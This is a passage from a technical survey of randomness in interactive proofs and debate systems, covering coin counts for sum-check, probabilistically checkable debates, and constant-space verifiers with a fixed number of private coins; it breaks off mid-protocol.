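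For 1,024 unknowns and 4,000 conditions with three unknowns each, the degrees add up to at most 12,000. With a prime between 2<sup>24</sup> and 2<sup>25</sup>, the verifier tosses 24 coins per round, 24,576 in all, and a false claim passes these rounds less than 0.1 percent of the time. The verifier needs about 20 more coins to choose the prime, because the true count might be a multiple of any one fixed prime.

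Leshkowitz describes a version that uses fewer coins to check the claim that no assignment satisfies the conditions. It combines log<sub>2</sub> *n* unknowns into each variable, so each variable has *n* possible values. In the example, this reduces the number of rounds from 1,024 to 103. The degrees rise about a thousandfold, so each round needs 34 coins for the same error, but the total falls to 3,502. In general, this version uses on the order of *n* coins instead of *n* log *n*.

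A claim about a board game takes more coin tosses to check. It contains steps of the form "for every move by the opponent", which become multiplications instead of additions. Each multiplication can double the degree, so the protocol needs extra rounds to reduce it. A version by Alexander Shen uses about *n*<sup>2</sup>/2 extra rounds for *n* unknowns. With 1,000 unknowns and 30 coins per round, the verifier tosses about 15 million coins.

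A verifier with little memory can check as much if its coins are private. Condon's *The Complexity of Space Bounded Interactive Proof Systems* surveys what verifiers with logarithmic memory and polynomial time can check. They can check all of PSPACE with polynomially many private coins, but only P with public coins.

### Coins that the prover must not foresee

In sum-check, the prover must not be able to predict the verifier's choices. If the prover had known that the verifier would pick 10, it would have sent 29*X* + 245. Modulo 257, the values of this polynomial at 0 and 1 add up to 5, as the verifier requires, and its value at 10 is 21, the true sum. The prover could then have told the truth and passed every remaining check.

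This is why a verifier cannot simply stretch a short seed with a generator such as Nisan's. If it stretched 200 public coins into thousands, a prover with unlimited computing power could usually work out the seed from the first few hundred and predict the rest.

Private coins avoid this direct attack, but a prover can still cheat in far more ways in a conversation than with a written certificate. There are only 2<sup>*L*</sup> possible certificates of *L* bits, whereas in a conversation the prover's reply can depend on everything the verifier has sent. If the verifier sends *c* bits in total, there are up to 2<sup>*c*+1</sup> points at which the prover may have to reply. With replies of *p* bits, there can be as many as 2 to the power *p* × 2<sup>*c*+1</sup> strategies, and shortened randomness has to work against all of them.

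For a given claim, a long enough list of random coin strings would do this. If the verifier sends 100 bits and each reply has 1,000 bits, a single list of 2<sup>117</sup> random strings would almost certainly give every strategy a chance of success within 0.1 of its chance with fresh coins. Choosing a string from the list takes 117 coins, even if the verifier originally tossed a million. Most of the 117 coins are due to the 100 bits the verifier sends.

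Benny Applebaum and Eyal Golombek studied this kind of saving in *On the Randomness Complexity of Interactive Proofs and Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2021). They cut the coin budget to about the number of bits that the verifier sends, but they need something extra in each case:

- The verifier can be a circuit with information for each input length built in. No unproven assumption is then necessary.
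- The parties can share a public random string, which they may reuse for many proofs. This also needs no unproven assumption.
- A verifier with neither of these can make the saving if the number of rounds is constant and a certain assumption about the difficulty of computation holds. Researchers had already used that assumption to remove coins from ordinary algorithms.

This saves almost no random bits for sum-check, because the verifier sends nearly every coin it tosses. The result is useful for private-coin proofs in which the verifier tosses many coins but sends little to the prover.

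Repeating a proof to reduce the error raises a similar problem. With a written certificate, the verifier can choose its repeated checks by walking on an expander graph, because the certificate determines in advance which coin strings are bad. In a conversation, each reply can change which later coins would be bad. In *Randomness in Interactive Proofs* (1991), Bellare, Goldreich and Goldwasser got around this problem for public-coin proofs without any unproven assumption.

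Suppose the verifier tosses *l* coins in each round and errs with probability at most 1/3. The standard way to reduce the error to 2<sup>−*k*</sup> is to run order *k* copies of the conversation side by side and take a majority vote, which uses order *lk* coins per round. Bellare and colleagues also run copies side by side, but in each round they toss coins only for a short seed, made of two *l*-bit numbers *a* and *b*, and compute every copy's coins from it. Copy number *i* receives *a* × *i* + *b*, calculated in a finite field, so any two copies have independent coins.

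Pairwise independence is enough to make the average over many copies reliable for all but a small fraction of seeds. Which seeds are bad depends on the prover's earlier replies, but the verifier draws a new random seed in every round, so the prover cannot know that seed when choosing those replies.

For ten rounds of 100 coins and an error of 1 percent, the method takes 200 coins per round, compared with about 8,000 for independent copies, but it runs 3.6 million copies instead of about 80, and the prover has to answer in all of them. To reach much smaller errors, Bellare and colleagues choose several seeds per round by a walk on an expander graph, which takes O(*l* + *k*) coins per round. For private-coin proofs, they knew of no comparable method except to convert the proof to public coins first, which itself uses coins.

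A conversation that uses few coins also needs few rounds. In a public-coin proof, Bellare and colleagues merge neighbouring rounds into blocks that each use order log *n* coins. The prover sends its replies to every coin string for the block, and the verifier then tosses the coins to choose which replies to follow. Leshkowitz extended this reduction in rounds to private-coin proofs, and proved that any proof with *r* coins has a public-coin version with O(*r*/log *r*) rounds and O(*r*) coins.

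Leshkowitz also argued that a general reduction to still fewer rounds is out of reach, because it would give a way to refute unsatisfiable lists of conditions, with a prover's help, in time 2<sup>*o*(*n*)</sup>, where the exponent grows more slowly than the number of unknowns. That seemed implausible in 2022. The satisfiability algorithm of October 2026 now refutes such lists in that time without a prover when each condition has three unknowns, so the argument is persuasive only for lists in which conditions can be arbitrarily long.

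### What a refuter changes

Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, let a prover and a refuter take turns writing on a shared record that both can read in full. The verifier sends no messages during the debate. Afterwards, it tosses its coins, reads a few non-adaptively chosen bits of the record and names a winner.

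Condon and colleagues proved that a verifier can check every claim in PSPACE with O(log *n*) coins while reading only a constant number of bits of the debate. A good prover always wins if the claim is true, and a good refuter limits the prover's chance of winning to at most one half if it is false. The verifier could judge the same claims without coins by reading the entire debate, so the coins here reduce how much it has to read. If it used no coins and still read only a constant number of bits, it could check only the claims in P.

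The listing argument does not reduce these debates to NP certificates. The coin strings are still few enough to list, but the prover would also have to answer everything the refuter might write. If the refuter makes 1,000 yes-or-no moves, there are 2<sup>1000</sup> possible sequences of moves.

The construction starts from a game that is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. A prover and a refuter take turns choosing yes or no for *n* unknowns in a formula, which the prover wants to make true and the refuter wants to make false. If they wrote their choices on the record, the verifier would have to read all *n*. Having one player summarize the choices at the end would not solve this, because that player could misquote the other.

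So in each round, the player whose turn it is writes a tree of positions in the game. The tree contains the player's own choice in every position that the opponent has properly raised so far. An honest player never changes a choice, so each of its trees contains all its earlier ones. The verifier proceeds as follows:

1. It reads the last tree from each player. If a tree shows two different choices by its author in the same position, the author loses. Otherwise the two trees have exactly one longest path in common.
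2. If this path contains all *n* choices, it is a finished game, and the verifier evaluates the formula to see who won.
3. If the path is shorter, one of the players has stalled. The verifier picks one of the prover's earlier rounds at random and reads the tree from that round and the refuter's tree just before it. Each must be valid and form part of its author's final tree, or the author loses.
4. If both trees pass, the verifier finds the longest path that these two trees share. The prover wins if this path ends with a choice by the refuter. If it ends with a choice by the prover, the prover has ignored the refuter's reply to that choice, and it loses.

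Suppose the claim is false and the refuter is honest. The prover would lose a finished game, so it has to keep the final path shorter than *n* choices. But it can pass the check only in rounds where it lengthened the path, and there are at most *n* − 1 of those. In a debate of 1,001 rounds about a game of 100 choices, the verifier uses nine coins to pick one of 499 rounds. At most 99 of those rounds pass, so the prover escapes detection at most about one time in five. Adding more rounds makes escape less likely and requires very few extra coins.

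The verifier still reads four whole trees, each of which may be thousands of bits long. To reduce this to a constant number of bits, both players write their trees in a code that spreads errors. When the debate ends, the prover adds a probabilistically checkable proof for every coin string the verifier might toss, showing that the verifier would have accepted with those coins. There are only polynomially many coin strings, so the listing trick that limits a single prover to NP also helps reduce how much the verifier reads.

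The prover could still misquote the refuter in its final message. The verifier therefore compares randomly chosen bits of the refuter's original moves with the copies the prover used. A refuter might also spoil the procedure by encoding a move badly, so the prover may instead prove that the encoding is bad. Together, these tests take O(log *n*) coins.

Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues showed in *Random Debaters and the Hardness of Approximating Stochastic Functions* that a party writing random bits can replace a skilled refuter. The debates still cover PSPACE, with the verifier tossing O(log *n*) coins and reading a constant number of bits. However, the random party tosses polynomially many coins. A skilled refuter makes well-chosen objections instead and needs no randomness, because the player with a winning position in such a debate always has a fixed winning strategy.

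Refuters also help verifiers with little memory. In *The Complexity of Debate Checking*, Demirci, Say and Yakaryılmaz studied verifiers that read a debate once, in order, with logarithmic memory and polynomial time. They proved that O(log *n*) coins let such a verifier check all of PSPACE, whereas without coins it can check only P. The table compares these debates with single-prover conversations, in which the verifier keeps its coins private. All the verifiers run in polynomial time, and those in the third column can read and store everything.

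| Who argues | Coins | Claims checked with polynomial memory | Claims checked with logarithmic memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prover | None | NP | NL |
| One prover | Order log *n* | NP | NP |
| One prover | Polynomially many | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Prover and refuter | None | PSPACE | P |
| Prover and refuter | Order log *n* | PSPACE | PSPACE |

### Shorter debates and the coins that remain

The construction by Condon and colleagues makes debates very long, because the players keep repeating earlier moves. In 2011, Drucker, in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, found a way to avoid most of the repetition. The construction starts with an ordinary debate that a circuit of *s* elementary logic gates can judge by reading all of it. It produces a debate whose total length is *s* times a power of log *s*. The new verifier reads a constant number of bits and tosses

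log<sub>2</sub> *s* + log<sub>2</sub>(polylog *s*)

coins, where polylog *s* stands for some fixed power of log *s*.

Drucker's main idea comes from work on communication over noisy lines. In the 1990s, Leonard Schulman showed how two parties can encode a conversation so that it succeeds even if an adversary corrupts a small fraction of the bits. The encoding lengthens the conversation by only a constant factor. Drucker requires the debaters to use a later code of this kind, by Mark Braverman and Anup Rao.

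If the claim is false and the refuter plays a winning strategy in this code, changing a few bits of the record can't make the prover the winner. Decoding treats those changes as noise and still recovers a debate in which the refuter followed its strategy, so the refuter still wins. Every record on which the prover wins therefore differs from the real one in at least a constant fraction of its bits. Drucker calls such a debate *stable*.

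The players might not use the code correctly, so the protocol adds a debate, with a constant number of turns, about whether they did. The prover then writes a final proof that it wins on this record, and the verifier checks the proof against the record at a few random places. Because a losing record is far from every winning one, the verifier catches a false claim with a fixed probability, however long the debate is. The proof has near-linear length, so the whole debate stays close to *s* bits.

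The leading term, log<sub>2</sub> *s*, is 19.9 for *s* = 10<sup>6</sup> and 29.9 for *s* = 10<sup>9</sup>. The remaining term depends on the power of log *s*. If that power were three, the term would add about 13 coins at a million gates and 15 at a billion. A circuit a thousand times larger would then need about 12 more coins in total.

Drucker estimates that the earlier approach makes the debate's length grow at least cubically. For *s* = 10<sup>6</sup>, the verifier would choose among about 10<sup>18</sup> possible checks, which takes 60 coins instead of 20 in the leading term. The verifier can easily flip 40 more coins, but a debate of 10<sup>18</sup> bits would fill 125 petabytes. Drucker's construction therefore helps the debaters, who have to write the debate, more than the verifier.

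The refuter saves far more coins when the comparison is with a single prover. The sum-check protocol for a game with 1,000 unknowns used about 15 million coins. If a circuit of 100,000 gates can judge the same game, the leading term in Drucker's debate, log *s*, is 17 coins, and a factor of (log *s*)³ inside the logarithm would add about 12. One run guarantees only some fixed chance of catching a false claim, so a cautious verifier would repeat the debate and toss more coins. Even so, the number of coins grows with the logarithm of the circuit's size instead of a power of the number of unknowns. The refuter brings no such saving for claims in NP, because a verifier can already check a written certificate with order log *n* coins by reading it in a constant number of places.

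The number of coins still grows logarithmically because the verifier must choose where to read. Suppose a verifier that makes a constant number of queries, *q*, needed only 0.9 log<sub>2</sub> *s* coins. By the coverage bound, it could reach at most *q* × *s*<sup>0.9</sup> positions, and nothing written elsewhere could affect the result. One could then decide the claim by trying all possible contents of those positions, in time roughly 2 to the power *q* × *s*<sup>0.9</sup>.

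For the formula game, *s* is nearly proportional to the length *n* of the formula. A saving of this kind would therefore solve a problem as hard as any in PSPACE in time 2 to the power *n*<sup>1−δ</sup>, for some fixed δ above zero, which Drucker regarded as a huge algorithmic breakthrough. The satisfiability algorithm of October 2026 does not achieve this, because it applies to an easier problem without an opponent's moves and reduces the exponent only by a factor of about √log *n*.

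## A fixed number of coins against one prover, 2010 to 2022

Fingerprinting, sum-check and probabilistically checkable debates all use more coins as the input grows. But A. C. Cem Say and Abuzer Yakaryılmaz proved in *Finite state verifiers with constant randomness* that a verifier with a fixed amount of memory and a single prover can check exactly the problems in NL using a fixed number of private coins, however long the input is.

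*Real-Time, Constant-Space, Constant-Randomness Verifiers* (Dolu, Ersoy and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple example that needs only one coin toss. The verifier must check a claim that two texts, separated by a marker, are identical. It reads the input once and cannot remember the first text until it reaches the second, so the prover writes a third copy as a certificate. The verifier tosses a coin to choose one of the two texts and compares it with the certificate symbol by symbol. If the texts differ, the certificate cannot match both, so the verifier rejects at least half the time.

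The number of coins needed to compare two copies inside a certificate grew with the length of the copies. Here one coin is enough because the texts are in the input, and the verifier can read the certificate alongside either of them.

### Machines with several reading heads

A *finite automaton* is a machine whose only memory is its current state, one of a fixed number. It reads the input through a head that sees one symbol at a time. A *multihead automaton* has several heads on the same input. At each step, its state and the symbols under the heads determine its possible moves. A move changes the state and shifts each head by at most one position. If several moves are possible, the automaton may guess which to make, and it accepts an input if some sequence of guesses leads to an accepting state.

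An automaton with one head cannot check whether a string consists of some 0s followed by equally many 1s, because it cannot keep count once there are more 0s than states. An automaton with two heads can do this by starting one head at the first 0 and the other at the first 1, then moving them right together. It accepts the string if both heads reach the end of their stretch at the same time.

In 1972, Juris Hartmanis proved that automata that can guess and have a fixed number of heads solve exactly the problems in NL. A head on an input of *n* symbols can be in *n* + 2 places, counting a marker at each end, so its position stores about log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits. Gezer and Say (2025), in *P has polynomial-time finite-state verifiers*, convert a machine with *c* × log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits of memory into an automaton with *c* + 5 heads. The number of heads depends on the problem, and no single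 number is enough for all of NL, because each additional head lets the automata solve more problems.

### Following one head in secret

The verifier has one head on the input, so it cannot run a four-head automaton by itself. The prover writes out a run as a certificate, which lists the symbols that all *k* heads read and the move the automaton makes at each step.

The verifier tosses *r* coins, where *r* is log<sub>2</sub> *k* rounded up, and uses them to choose one of the *k* heads. It moves its own head as the chosen head would move, and rejects as soon as the symbol it reads differs from the one in the certificate. It accepts the certificate's readings for the other *k* − 1 heads without checking them. Besides the automaton's state, it only has to remember which head it chose.

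If the claim is true, the prover can describe a real accepting run, and the verifier always accepts. If the claim is false, no such run exists, so the prover has to misreport what at least one head sees. The verifier is following that head with probability at least 2<sup>−*r*</sup>.

Over *m* rounds, each with its own copy of the run and fresh coins, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most (1 − 2<sup>−*r*</sup>)<sup>*m*</sup>. With four heads, *r* is 2, so the verifier accepts a false claim in a single round with probability at most 3/4. The error is at most 1.002 percent after 16 rounds, so guaranteeing less than 1 percent takes 17 rounds and 34 coins. The verifier tosses 34 coins whether the input has a thousand symbols or a billion.

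| Heads | Coins per round | Rounds for an error of 1 percent | Coins in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 2 | 17 | 34 |
| 8 | 3 | 35 | 105 |
| 16 | 4 | 72 | 288 |

The certificate can be extremely long. An automaton with *k* heads has (*n* + 2)<sup>*k*</sup> configurations for each of its states, so an honest run may take about *n*<sup>*k*</sup> steps. With four heads and 1,000 symbols, that is about a trillion steps, which the prover has to write out 17 times. Two heads on a million symbols can also take about a trillion steps, but the verifier then needs only 7 coins. The number of coins therefore depends on *k* and not on the length of the input or the certificate.

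Say and Yakaryılmaz require the error to be below one half, and a single coin is too few for that. One toss gives the verifier two equally likely courses of action, so if it can err on some input, it errs there at least half the time. Two coins are enough for a two-head automaton, since two rounds reduce the error to 1/4.

### Why a fixed number of coins stops at NL

A verifier that tosses at most *r* coins can toss them all at the start, and each of the 2<sup>*r*</sup> outcomes then gives a verifier that uses no coins. One machine with logarithmic memory can simulate all of these verifiers at once. It guesses the certificate symbol by symbol, gives each symbol to every verifier, and accepts if more than half of them accept. With six coins there are 64 verifiers, so if each needs 80 bits of memory, the machine stores 5,120 bits plus a little bookkeeping.

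The machine also needs a limit on how long a certificate it guesses. Because *r* is fixed, the verifiers have only polynomially many joint configurations. If a joint configuration occurs twice, the prover could have left out everything in between. So if any certificate works, one of polynomial length does too, and the machine can stop guessing beyond that length.

In a conversation, the prover must again give the same reply to coinless verifiers that have sent the same messages so far. The machine groups the verifiers by the messages they have sent and rejects any guess that gives different replies within a group.

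This argument works even if the original verifier has logarithmic memory. So with a fixed number of coins, a verifier gains nothing from having logarithmic rather than constant memory, or from talking to the prover rather than reading a certificate. It also cannot check every claim in NP unless NL equals NP. With logarithmically many coins, a verifier with logarithmic memory can check all of NP. The argument fails in that case because there are polynomially many coinless verifiers, and their configurations no longer fit into the machine's memory.

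The difference arises because the verifier reads a satisfiability certificate only once and cannot find its values anywhere else. In the hidden-head method, every reported symbol is in the input, which the verifier can re-read.

A verifier that cannot go back in the input can check less. With a fixed number of coins, it can check exactly the problems that multihead automata solve when their heads move only to the right. These include recognizing strings that are not palindromes, but not recognizing palindromes, which read the same in both directions. Dolu and colleagues studied a weaker verifier that also cannot pause on the input. It can check every problem that an automaton with two heads that move only to the right solves without guessing.

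The verifier also has to read the certificate alongside the input. *Classical and quantum Merlin-Arthur automata* (Yakaryılmaz, 2024) considers a coinless automaton that reads the whole certificate first. If the automaton has 1,000 states, only its current state carries over to the input, so a ten-bit certificate would have served as well. A fixed number of coins would change little, because it amounts to a fixed number of coinless verifiers, which together can carry over only a fixed amount of information.

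### What secrecy adds

The hidden-head method fails if the prover sees the coins while it is still supplying the evidence, because it can then lie about the other heads. Fresh coins in the next round do not help, because the prover sees those too.

A verifier with constant memory and a fixed number of public coins can check only *regular* languages, whatever method it uses. These are the problems that a one-head automaton can solve without a prover, such as deciding whether a string contains an even number of ones.

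With private coins, the same certificate has to convince the coinless verifiers for most coin outcomes. These verifiers may have their heads at different places on the input, so the certificate has to match what all of them read, and one physical head can do the work of many. With public coins, the prover can give each coinless verifier its own evidence. Each verifier is then a one-head automaton with guessing, which recognizes only regular languages, and a majority vote among a fixed number of such automata still recognizes only regular languages.

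Coins tossed in the middle of a conversation are harder to handle, because the prover has to send its earlier messages before it knows the outcome. Gezer and Say handle them with *alternating* automata, in which some choices succeed if any option succeeds and others only if every option does. With a single head, these automata also recognize only regular languages.

Public coins cannot replace private ones, even in unlimited numbers. Gezer and Say, in *Finite State Verifiers with Both Private and Public Coins*, cite a proof by Cynthia Dwork and Larry Stockmeyer that a constant-memory verifier with only public coins cannot check palindromes. A fixed number of private coins is enough, because two heads moving inwards from opposite ends of the input can compare the symbols in pairs.

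The table shows what a verifier with constant memory can check. It can move back and forth in the input but reads the evidence only once.

| Help from a prover | Coins | Claims it can check |
|---|---|---|
| None | Up to polynomially many | Regular |
| Certificate | None | Regular |
| Conversation | A fixed number, public | Regular |
| Certificate or conversation | A fixed number, private | NL |

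So this verifier benefits from a few coins or a prover only when it has both. A verifier with logarithmic memory does not depend on secrecy in the same way, because it can check every claim in NL without coins.

The prover could instead hand over the complete certificate before the first coin toss, but someone would then have to store it, and it may describe trillions of steps. With secret coins, the verifier can receive the certificate one symbol at a time and store none of it.

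### Certificates that never end

The 34-coin check has a weak error of at most 1 percent, but a dishonest prover may be able to keep the verifier running forever.

One example is the two-head test for 0s followed by equally many 1s. The first head stays at the first 0 while the second moves to the first 1. A dishonest prover can report endlessly that both heads are reading a 0. If the verifier is following the second head, it soon reaches a 1 and rejects. If it is following the first, it stays at a 0 forever, and everything it reads agrees with the certificate.

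More rounds do not help, because the prover can trap the verifier in the first round, and then the second never begins. With four heads, the prover may succeed with probability up to 3/4. A verifier with logarithmic memory could count its steps and reject once the count exceeded the length of any honest run. Counting to *n*<sup>4</sup> takes about 80 bits for an input of a million symbols and about 120 bits for a billion, so a verifier with fixed memory cannot keep such a count for every input.

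Say and Yakaryılmaz reduced the strong error below one half by making the verifier reject some claims without looking at the certificate. It tosses *r* + 1 additional coins and rejects immediately with probability (2<sup>*r*</sup> − 1)/2<sup>*r*+1</sup>. Otherwise it runs one round of the usual check. For *r* = 2, the probability of immediate rejection is 3/8, so the verifier accepts a true claim with probability 5/8. It rejects a false claim with probability at least 3/8 + 5/8 × 1/4 = 17/32. In general, the strong error is at most

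(2<sup>2*r*</sup> − 1)/2<sup>2*r*+1</sup>

which is 15/32 for *r* = 2 and 63/128 for *r* = 3. Because this is always below one half, the class of claims that the verifier can check is still exactly NL when running forever counts as an error. In practice the guarantee is nearly worthless. With four heads, the verifier may be right about a false claim only 53 percent of the time, and it cannot improve on this by a majority vote, because a vote has to wait for every run to finish.

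### Heads that always come to a stop

Gezer (2019), in *Windable Heads & Recognizing NL with Constant Randomness*, traced the problem to particular heads. A head is *windable* if false readings of the other heads can make a verifier that follows this head run forever. Gezer found a method whose strong error depends on the number of windable heads instead of the total number of heads. If two of four heads are windable, the bound on this error falls from 15/32 to 3/8. If at most one head is windable, the error can be made as small as desired.

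Gezer and Say proved in *Constant-Space, Constant-Randomness Verifiers with Arbitrarily Small Error* (2020, journal version 2022) that one non-windable head is enough. They call such a head *safe* and a windable one *risky*. In the test for zeros and ones, the second head is safe because it moves right at every step until it reaches the end.

Their verifier follows a safe head most of the time, so an endless certificate rarely traps it. It still has to follow each risky head occasionally, because otherwise the prover could lie about that head without being caught. Let *P* be the probability that the verifier follows a risky head in a given round, and let *p* be the probability of the head it chooses least often. The prover can trap the verifier with probability at most *P*, and the verifier accepts a false claim after *m* rounds with probability at most (1 − *p*)<sup>*m*</sup>. The designer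 first makes *P* small, then chooses *m* large enough to compensate for the small *p*.

Automata with a safe head solve exactly the problems that multihead automata can solve in *linear time*, meaning at most *c* × *n* steps for some constant *c*. If an automaton runs in linear time, we can add a timer head that moves right once every *c* steps, and have the automaton reject if the timer head reaches the end. The timer head is safe because no false reading can stop it from moving. Conversely, an automaton with a safe head can never return to the same state with that head in the same place, because a prover could then repeat the steps in between forever. The number of steps is therefore at most (*n* + 2) times the number of states.

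Adding the timer to a linear-time automaton with four heads gives it five heads. Suppose the four original heads are risky and the strong error has to be at most 1 percent. The verifier can then follow the risky heads with a total probability of 1/128, or 1/512 each. By Gezer and Say's formulas, it needs 2,356 rounds of ten coins, or 23,560 coins, while a weak error of at most 1 percent takes only 34. For an error of one in a million, the totals are about 1.3 billion coins for strong error and 98 for weak error. These numbers do not depend on the length of the input, but the larger ones are hardly practical.

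### What remains open

Linear-time multihead automata can recognize palindromes and strings with equally many zeros and ones in any order. Gezer and Say found no such automaton for another problem in NL, deciding whether a reader can get from one web page to another by following links. The obvious method may follow *n* links and search the whole list of links for each one, taking about *n*<sup>2</sup> steps. They conjectured that some problems in NL have no linear-time multihead automaton, but could not prove it.

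They did prove that a machine with guessing and logarithmic memory can simulate any linear-time multihead automaton in order *n*<sup>2</sup>/log *n* steps. A problem in NL that takes such machines longer than that would therefore confirm the conjecture, but they knew of no such problem. Confirming the conjecture would not settle how many coins the verifier needs, since another method might achieve a small strong error without a safe head.

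Gezer and Say also found a limit on running time that applies to every method. Suppose that, for some false claim, a certificate keeps a verifier with *r* coins running for much longer than *n* to the power 2<sup>*r*−1</sup> steps, whatever the coins show. Half of the coinless verifiers have only about that many joint configurations, so they must repeat one. The prover can then endlessly repeat the part of the certificate read between the two occurrences, which traps the verifier at least half the time. For two coins, the limit is about *n*<sup>2</sup> steps.

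It remained open whether a fixed number of coins is enough to make the strong error arbitrarily small for every problem in NL. In September 2026, Gezer still described the single-prover result as covering only part of NL.

If the total number of coins may grow, the verifier can handle all of NL by using public coins as a clock. In Gezer and Say's method, it decides privately in each round whether to follow a head or keep time. To keep time, it starts at the first symbol and moves its head left or right at random until it reaches one end of the input. It rejects when several walks in a row end on the right. For 1,000 symbols, a walk ends on the right with probability 1/1,001, so two in a row take about a million attempts.

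The prover sees the public coins but not the verifier's private decision. Because the verifier nearly always keeps time correctly, it will usually time out on an endless certificate and reject. With polynomially many public coins and a fixed number of private ones, the verifier can check all of P, and therefore all of NL, with a strong error as small as desired. In a debate, a refuter rather than a time limit can end the endless round, and the total number of coins stays fixed.

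## A fixed number of coins in a debate, 2012 to 2026

A verifier with constant memory and a fixed number of private coins can check the claims in NL with a single prover. If a refuter is added, the verifier can check the claims in P, and if the refuter may also keep messages secret from the prover, it can check those in PSPACE and beyond. H. Gökalp Demirci and Say proved this in *Checking generalized debates with small space and randomness*, and Demirci and colleagues extended it in 2014. In their debates for P, however, a dishonest prover had a good chance of keeping the verifier running forever. Gezer solved that problem in 2026 by letting the refuter give up a round.

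### What the refuter may hide

The prover and the refuter take turns writing one symbol at a time. The verifier sends no messages and reads the debate in order, unlike the verifiers that pick random positions in a finished record. It reads the input with one head that can move in both directions.

The refuter sees every message from the prover, but the prover may not see every message from the refuter. The idea comes from *Universal games of incomplete information* (Reif, 1979), which studies games where players can hide parts of their positions from each other. Demirci and colleagues compare the prover to a deaf debater who can follow the refuter only when she writes on a board. In a *complete-information* debate the prover sees all of the refuter's messages, in a *zero-information* debate it sees none, and in a *partial-information* debate the refuter decides for each message whether the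 prover sees it.

The table shows what a verifier with constant memory can check in each case with an error below one half, counting a run that never ends as an error.

| What the refuter hides | Without coins | With a fixed number of private coins |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Regular | P |
| Everything | NSPACE(*n*) | PSPACE |
| Some messages | E | EXPTIME |

Three of these classes are new here:

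- NSPACE(*n*) holds the problems solvable with guessing and an amount of memory proportional to the length of the input.
- E holds the problems solvable in time 2<sup>*cn*</sup> for some constant *c*, so doubling the length of the input squares the time limit.
- EXPTIME holds the problems solvable in time 2 to the power *n*<sup>*c*</sup> for some constant *c*. Example: who wins from a given position in chess on an *n* × *n* board?

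In every row, the class on the right is strictly larger than the one in the middle.

Secret messages help because they let the refuter direct a spot check without warning the prover. Suppose the prover writes out a long computation as a series of snapshots of a machine's memory, each *n* symbols long. The refuter secretly marks one place in a snapshot. The verifier remembers the few symbols there, moves its input head one step for each symbol it reads until it has counted off *n* of them, and compares the remembered symbols with those at the same place in the next snapshot. The prover has to get every place right because it can't see the mark and put its error somewhere else.

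The refuter must mark the place of the prover's mistake before the prover makes it. Demirci, Say and Yakaryılmaz (2012), in *Probabilistic verifiers for asymmetric debates*, explain that their definition allows this because it requires only that, for every cheating prover, some refuter defeats it. A prover that receives nothing from the refuter writes the same text whatever the refuter does, so some refuter will mark the right place in that text.

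A machine with one input head can count to *n*, which is enough to compare snapshots of length *n*. With *k* heads, it can count to about *n*<sup>*k*</sup> and compare snapshots of that length, so it can check computations that use polynomial memory. A fixed number of coins lets a verifier with one head check what would otherwise take many heads, which raises its power from NSPACE(*n*) to PSPACE.

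The verifier can check considerably less because it cannot talk to the players. Uriel Feige and Adi Shamir studied verifiers that can talk to each player privately. With unlimited coins, such a verifier needs only constant memory to check every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve at all.

### Checking P with one secret head

The web-page problem from NL becomes a typical problem in P if two players take turns choosing the next link and the question is whether the first player can force a visit to a given page. The first player can do this only if at least one link on each of their own turns, and every link on each of the second player's turns, leaves the first player in a winning position.

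An alternating multihead automaton can express this, using "there exists" choices for the first player's turns and "for all" choices for the second player's. K. N. King proved in 1988 that these automata, with any fixed number of heads, solve exactly the problems in P.

In the debate for such an automaton, the prover makes the "there exists" choices and the refuter makes the "for all" choices. The prover also reports the symbols under all *k* heads at each step. The verifier secretly follows one head, as in the single-prover method.

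If the claim is true, the prover can win whatever the refuter chooses, while reporting every symbol correctly. If the claim is false, the refuter can make choices that lead the automaton to reject, so the prover has to misreport the symbol under some head to avoid this. As before, enough rounds make the weak error as small as desired.

Complete-information debates with a fixed number of coins cannot decide problems outside P. As in the argument for NL, a single machine simulates all the coinless verifiers together, but here it is an alternating machine. Alternating machines with logarithmic memory solve exactly the problems in P. When the refuter hides messages, the prover has to plan for every situation the verifier might be in, given what the prover has heard. A thousand possible situations form 2<sup>1000</sup> possible sets, so these debates may have to be exponentially long, which is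 why they can decide much larger classes of problems.

Verifiers with logarithmic memory and no coins can check the same three classes, P, PSPACE and EXPTIME, so a few coins can replace logarithmic memory here. On an input of a million symbols, the position of a head is a 20-bit number. A verifier with 160 bits of spare memory can track eight heads, whereas one with constant memory follows a single head and relies on the threat of a check for the other seven. Any real judge has that much spare memory, so it would not need coins for this task.

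The coins have to stay secret here too. According to *Debates with small transparent quantum verifiers* (Yakaryılmaz, Say and Demirci, 2014), verifiers with constant memory and public coins can check only claims in NP, however many coins they toss. With unlimited private coins, they can check all of NSPACE(*n*) even without a refuter, which contains problems as hard as any in PSPACE.

A verifier with logarithmic memory and polynomial time can check every problem in PSPACE with order log *n* coins. It can check nothing outside PSPACE, even if it tosses more coins or the refuter hides some of its messages. *Checking generalized debates with small space and randomness* stated the same result, with unlimited coins, for debates in which the refuter hides all of its messages. The 2014 paper dropped that case, and the result probably does not hold there. A prover that hears nothing can write its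 whole speech in advance, so a polynomial-time verifier can check only claims of the form "there is a speech that no reply defeats". A standard argument shows that coins do not change this, and most complexity theorists believe that PSPACE contains much more.

### Why a timer is not enough

The protocol for P has the same weakness as the method for a single prover, because an undetected lie can keep the verifier in one round forever. Demirci and colleagues used the same remedy. The verifier rejects some claims at random, which leaves the strong error only just below one half.

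A timer might stop the automaton. King showed that if an automaton with *k* heads accepts an input of *n* symbols, the "there exists" player can force a win within *s* × (*n* + 2)<sup>*k*</sup> steps, where *s* is the number of states. Gezer therefore adds *k* more heads that count like an odometer. The first head moves right one symbol at a time, and when it passes the end of the input, it returns to the start and the second head moves by one. The automaton rejects when the last head runs out of input. The timer never causes a true claim to be rejected, and every correct run now ends in polynomial time.

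But the prover also reports the timer heads. If the verifier is following a different head, the prover can keep claiming that a timer head has not reached the end. The refuter sees the lie, but in the older protocol it can only continue making "for all" choices.

Letting the refuter accuse the prover of lying about head 3, for example, would not help, because a verifier following head 1 does not know where head 3 is and cannot check the accusation. If the verifier believed the refuter without checking, a dishonest refuter could defeat true claims.

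### Conceding a round

Gezer's solution is to let the refuter concede the round. The verifier does not have to check whether a concession is justified, because conceding can only help the prover. Each round starts the automaton from the beginning, with a newly chosen secret head, and each step goes as follows:

1. The prover reports the symbols under all 2*k* heads and proposes a move. The refuter sees this, and then either proposes a move or concedes.
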